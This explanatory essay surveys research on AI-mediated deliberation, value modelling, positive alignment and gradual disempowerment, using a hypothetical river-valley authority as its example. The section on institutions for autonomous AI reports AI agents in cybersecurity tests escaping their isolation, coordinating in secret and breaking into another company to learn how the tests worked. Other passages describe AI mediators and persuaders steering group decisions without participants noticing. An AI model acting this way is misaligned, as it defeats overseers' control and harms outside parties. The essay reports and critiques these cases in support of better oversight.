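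Participants still preferred to have a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, though their contributions were no more equal than before. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. The influence finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it suggests that organisers can't rely on satisfied participants to notice when a facilitator is steering them.

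The two studies set different kinds of task. The hiring groups could find a right answer by sharing facts, but no fact determines how much a conservation charity should get compared with a medical one. The valley authority faces both kinds of problem. AI may help residents combine what they know about the river, but there is less reason to expect it to settle how much a heron matters.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to structure deliberation around consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that a group may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement.

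*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that members of a citizens' assembly get to know one another and take responsibility for their proposals, while a machine that combines separate opinions creates no such group. This matters for a 200-year plan, which will need people to defend it when a later government wants the money. The paper concedes that assemblies usually accept whatever question their sponsors give them, and that AI might leave people freer to raise their own.

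### Agreement among those present

None of these experiments measured concern for later generations.

| Experiment | What the researchers mainly measured | Closest link to later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Support for a statement, and agreement within the group | Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 per cent |
| Córdova and colleagues | Unanimous choice of the right candidate | None |
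| Parisi and colleagues | Agreement on how to divide donations | The charities included environmental ones |

The rise in support for net zero was small and statistically marginal, and people may want lower emissions for their own benefit. The Habermas Machine is also not designed to consider anyone outside the group, because it chooses the statement it predicts the people present will rank highest. If all five residents would profit from draining the wetland and none would live to see the floods, an excellent mediator could help them agree to drain it.

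Organisers could add a sixth opinion on behalf of the residents of 2150, much as Future Design adds an imaginary future generation. In the original experiments, the machine's first statements weighted minority opinions by their share of the group, so one opinion in six would get about 17 per cent of the weight. But over 200 years, nearly everyone the decision affects is a future resident. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers can change the counting rule to strengthen minority voices. Designers could also give the 2150 opinion more weight, but they would then be deciding how much the future counts.

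It would also be hard to tell whether the sixth opinion was accurate. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, deliberate on people's behalf. The paper's reason for using them is that people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. A living person can correct an agent that misrepresents her, but people who will live in 2150 can't correct one that speaks for them today.

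### Aligned machines in misaligned institutions

AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what people intend or value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning each system with its owner is not enough, because the owner's goals may conflict with everyone else's. Their main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily users, advertisers count views and investors count quarterly revenue. An AI system could serve the platform perfectly and still keep the user scrolling late into the night. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems and institutions together, which they call *full-stack alignment*.

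They think much of what people value gets lost because of how institutions record it. One common method is to record preferences, such as what people click on, buy or vote for. These records don't include people's reasons, and nobody can tell from them whether a choice reflects an addiction or something the person would defend on reflection. Another method is to write values down as plain text, as when a developer instructs a model to be helpful. The model must then work out whether being helpful to a student means giving her the answers to a take-home exam. Text can also fill up with political slogans that show which side someone is on but not what they care about.

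*Thick models of value* specify what can count as a value. They can also record why someone holds a value, how it relates to other values and what would count as an improvement on it. Edelman and colleagues compare this structure to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they talk about.

In their fullest example, Klingefjord and colleagues used an AI interviewer to ask Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, rather than having them vote on the advice, which would have divided them. Some who began by citing the Bible later mentioned whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors, and how the choice related to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become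 wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a network, or *moral graph*, and used it to identify the values that the group as a whole considered wisest.

In a representative sample, 89 per cent of people agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is experimental evidence that people accept the method, but not that the winning values are wise. The method resembles coherent extrapolated volition, except that people make the judgments themselves instead of a machine predicting them.

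A record of reasons could be especially useful over long periods. Suppose the valley's charter requires the authority to keep 20 units of wetland, but in year 90 the river changes course, leaving them dry and forming a new marsh elsewhere. Officials who had only the rule might keep protecting the dry land. If the charter also explained that the wetland was protected because young fish need sheltered water, they would know to protect the new marsh.

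Knowing people's reasons does not remove conflicts of interest, though. A farmer may want to drain the wetland so his children can earn a living in the valley, and a fisher may want to keep it for the same reason. Someone also has to decide what to exclude. The moral graph leaves out goals that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, which a farmer close to bankruptcy might resent. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

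### Flourishing as a goal for AI

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A system can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or waste their time. The paper proposes a further aim, *positive alignment*: building AI that remains safe and actively supports human and ecological flourishing.

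Companies currently train many AI assistants to give the kind of reply people prefer when they compare two. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this very short-term measure rewards agreeable answers over useful ones. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and judged on later results, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. That would lengthen the horizon from the next reply to weeks or more, which is still far shorter than a generation.

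Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI designed to promote flourishing could easily become paternalistic. Its makers might build in hidden moral assumptions and push users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. To prevent this, Laukkonen and colleagues would let people and communities choose the goals a system helps them pursue. A person consents to an assistant's guidance when she asks it to hold her to her own long-term plans, but if a company chooses the plans for her, it is imposing its views. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, as in Ostrom's polycentric governance, so that no single company or government decides what flourishing means.

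These safeguards work best for people who can speak for themselves. A farmer could choose a system that helps him drain the wetland as cheaply as possible, and respecting his choice would not protect the fish. Supporting ecological flourishing will sometimes mean refusing what a user wants, so someone else has to set limits. Having many centres of oversight doesn't settle who that should be, and users might simply move to whichever centre allowed the most. *Positive Alignment* is a research agenda, so neither its claims nor these objections have been tested yet.

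Public funding for such work is uncertain. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had begun developing a programme on tools for imagining possible futures and turning conflicting values into shared plans. According to ARIA's *Collective Flourishing*, the agency has paused the programme while its director is on extended leave.

### Who decides what the machines are for?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, supposedly isolated from one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes how they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in breaking into another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the tests worked. Cooperation made the agents more capable, but it also led them to pursue aims that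 nobody had given them.

Törnberg therefore distinguishes what a group of agents can achieve from whether it keeps to the purposes people have set. He proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, including ways to challenge decisions and correct errors. Under the sixth, people decide the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue those goals. He adds that the people in charge must answer to those their decisions affect.

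Another principle is to keep judgments independent. Like people who all trust the same expert, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right.

Choices about ends and means may be hard to keep separate. If the valley authority decides to protect the fishery and lets agents choose what to measure, the agents might count adult fish, which are easier to find, and miss the loss of young ones. Speed creates another problem. Edelman and colleagues expect companies' AI systems to act faster than human regulators can respond, and suggest that AI representatives might negotiate limits for citizens, using records of what those citizens value. This could stop a harmful project in time, but the representatives would have to interpret public purposes in cases that no citizen had considered. Officials could reduce this risk by letting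 the representatives delay irreversible projects but never approve them.

Törnberg takes his principles from research on human institutions and accepts that they may not work for machines. He proposes giving similar groups of agents different rules and comparing the results, and he runs an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies several of the principles. He has not yet reported results. He notes that such experiments could show whether agents follow a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

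### When institutions no longer need people

Even if people keep formal authority over institutions, those institutions may have less reason to serve them. Governments need workers who pay taxes and soldiers who fight, and companies need staff and customers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence has helped to keep institutions serving people, and that it will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. The public could lose most of its influence without any AI rebelling, if many employers and ministries each replace people for sensible reasons.

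Suppose the valley's clinic costs 3 million a year and keeps people well enough to pay an extra 5 million in tax. An authority that cared only about revenue would keep it open. If machines later did most of the work and the clinic added only 1 million in tax, the same authority would close it.

Edelman and colleagues compare this prospect to states that live on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about how much of the neglect oil causes. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a fund meant to benefit later generations too. Wealthy democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but still vote.

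Supporters of the argument can reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police its streets and defend its borders. AI might eventually do those jobs, which oil never could. Voters would then depend on machines, and on whoever controlled them, to carry out their decisions. No past case is similar enough to show what would happen, so the argument remains a forecast.

It does describe the position some beings are already in. No government has ever needed the labour or votes of people born two centuries later, and the valley authority needs herons only if visitors pay to see them. If the argument is right, living people could come to depend more on the protections that future generations have now, such as guardians, constitutional rights and other people's goodwill. Unlike future generations, they could still protest.

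Edelman and colleagues suggest two economic remedies. Governments could put higher taxes on activities that do little for people. AI intermediaries could bargain for large groups of customers and pay companies according to how much they improved those customers' lives. Both depend on a measure of flourishing that companies can't manipulate, and the theorems about incomplete measures show how much harm a flawed one could do.

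### Persuasion

People who keep their votes may still lose control of how they form their opinions. In experiments, conversations with AI have shifted people's political opinions, and in some settings AI has matched or beaten human persuaders. The danger of gradual disempowerment lacks this kind of experimental support.

Small effects can decide close votes. If 10,000 residents favoured keeping the wetland by 52 to 48 per cent, a campaign that changed 201 supporters' minds would reverse the result. Conservationists could use the same technology, and AI might help voters check what both sides told them. But a company that expected to earn 2 million a year from the drained land would have money to spend on persuasion, while the people who would later suffer the floods could not pay for a campaign.

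An AI mediator can influence a group's decision even though, unlike a campaigner, it has no side to promote. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators had no instructions to favour any charity, yet the allocation of money still shifted. Before using AI in a real decision, the valley authority could put the same question to many groups of residents, randomly assigning them different AI systems or none. If the groups using one system were consistently more willing to drain the wetland, officials could look for the reason before work began.
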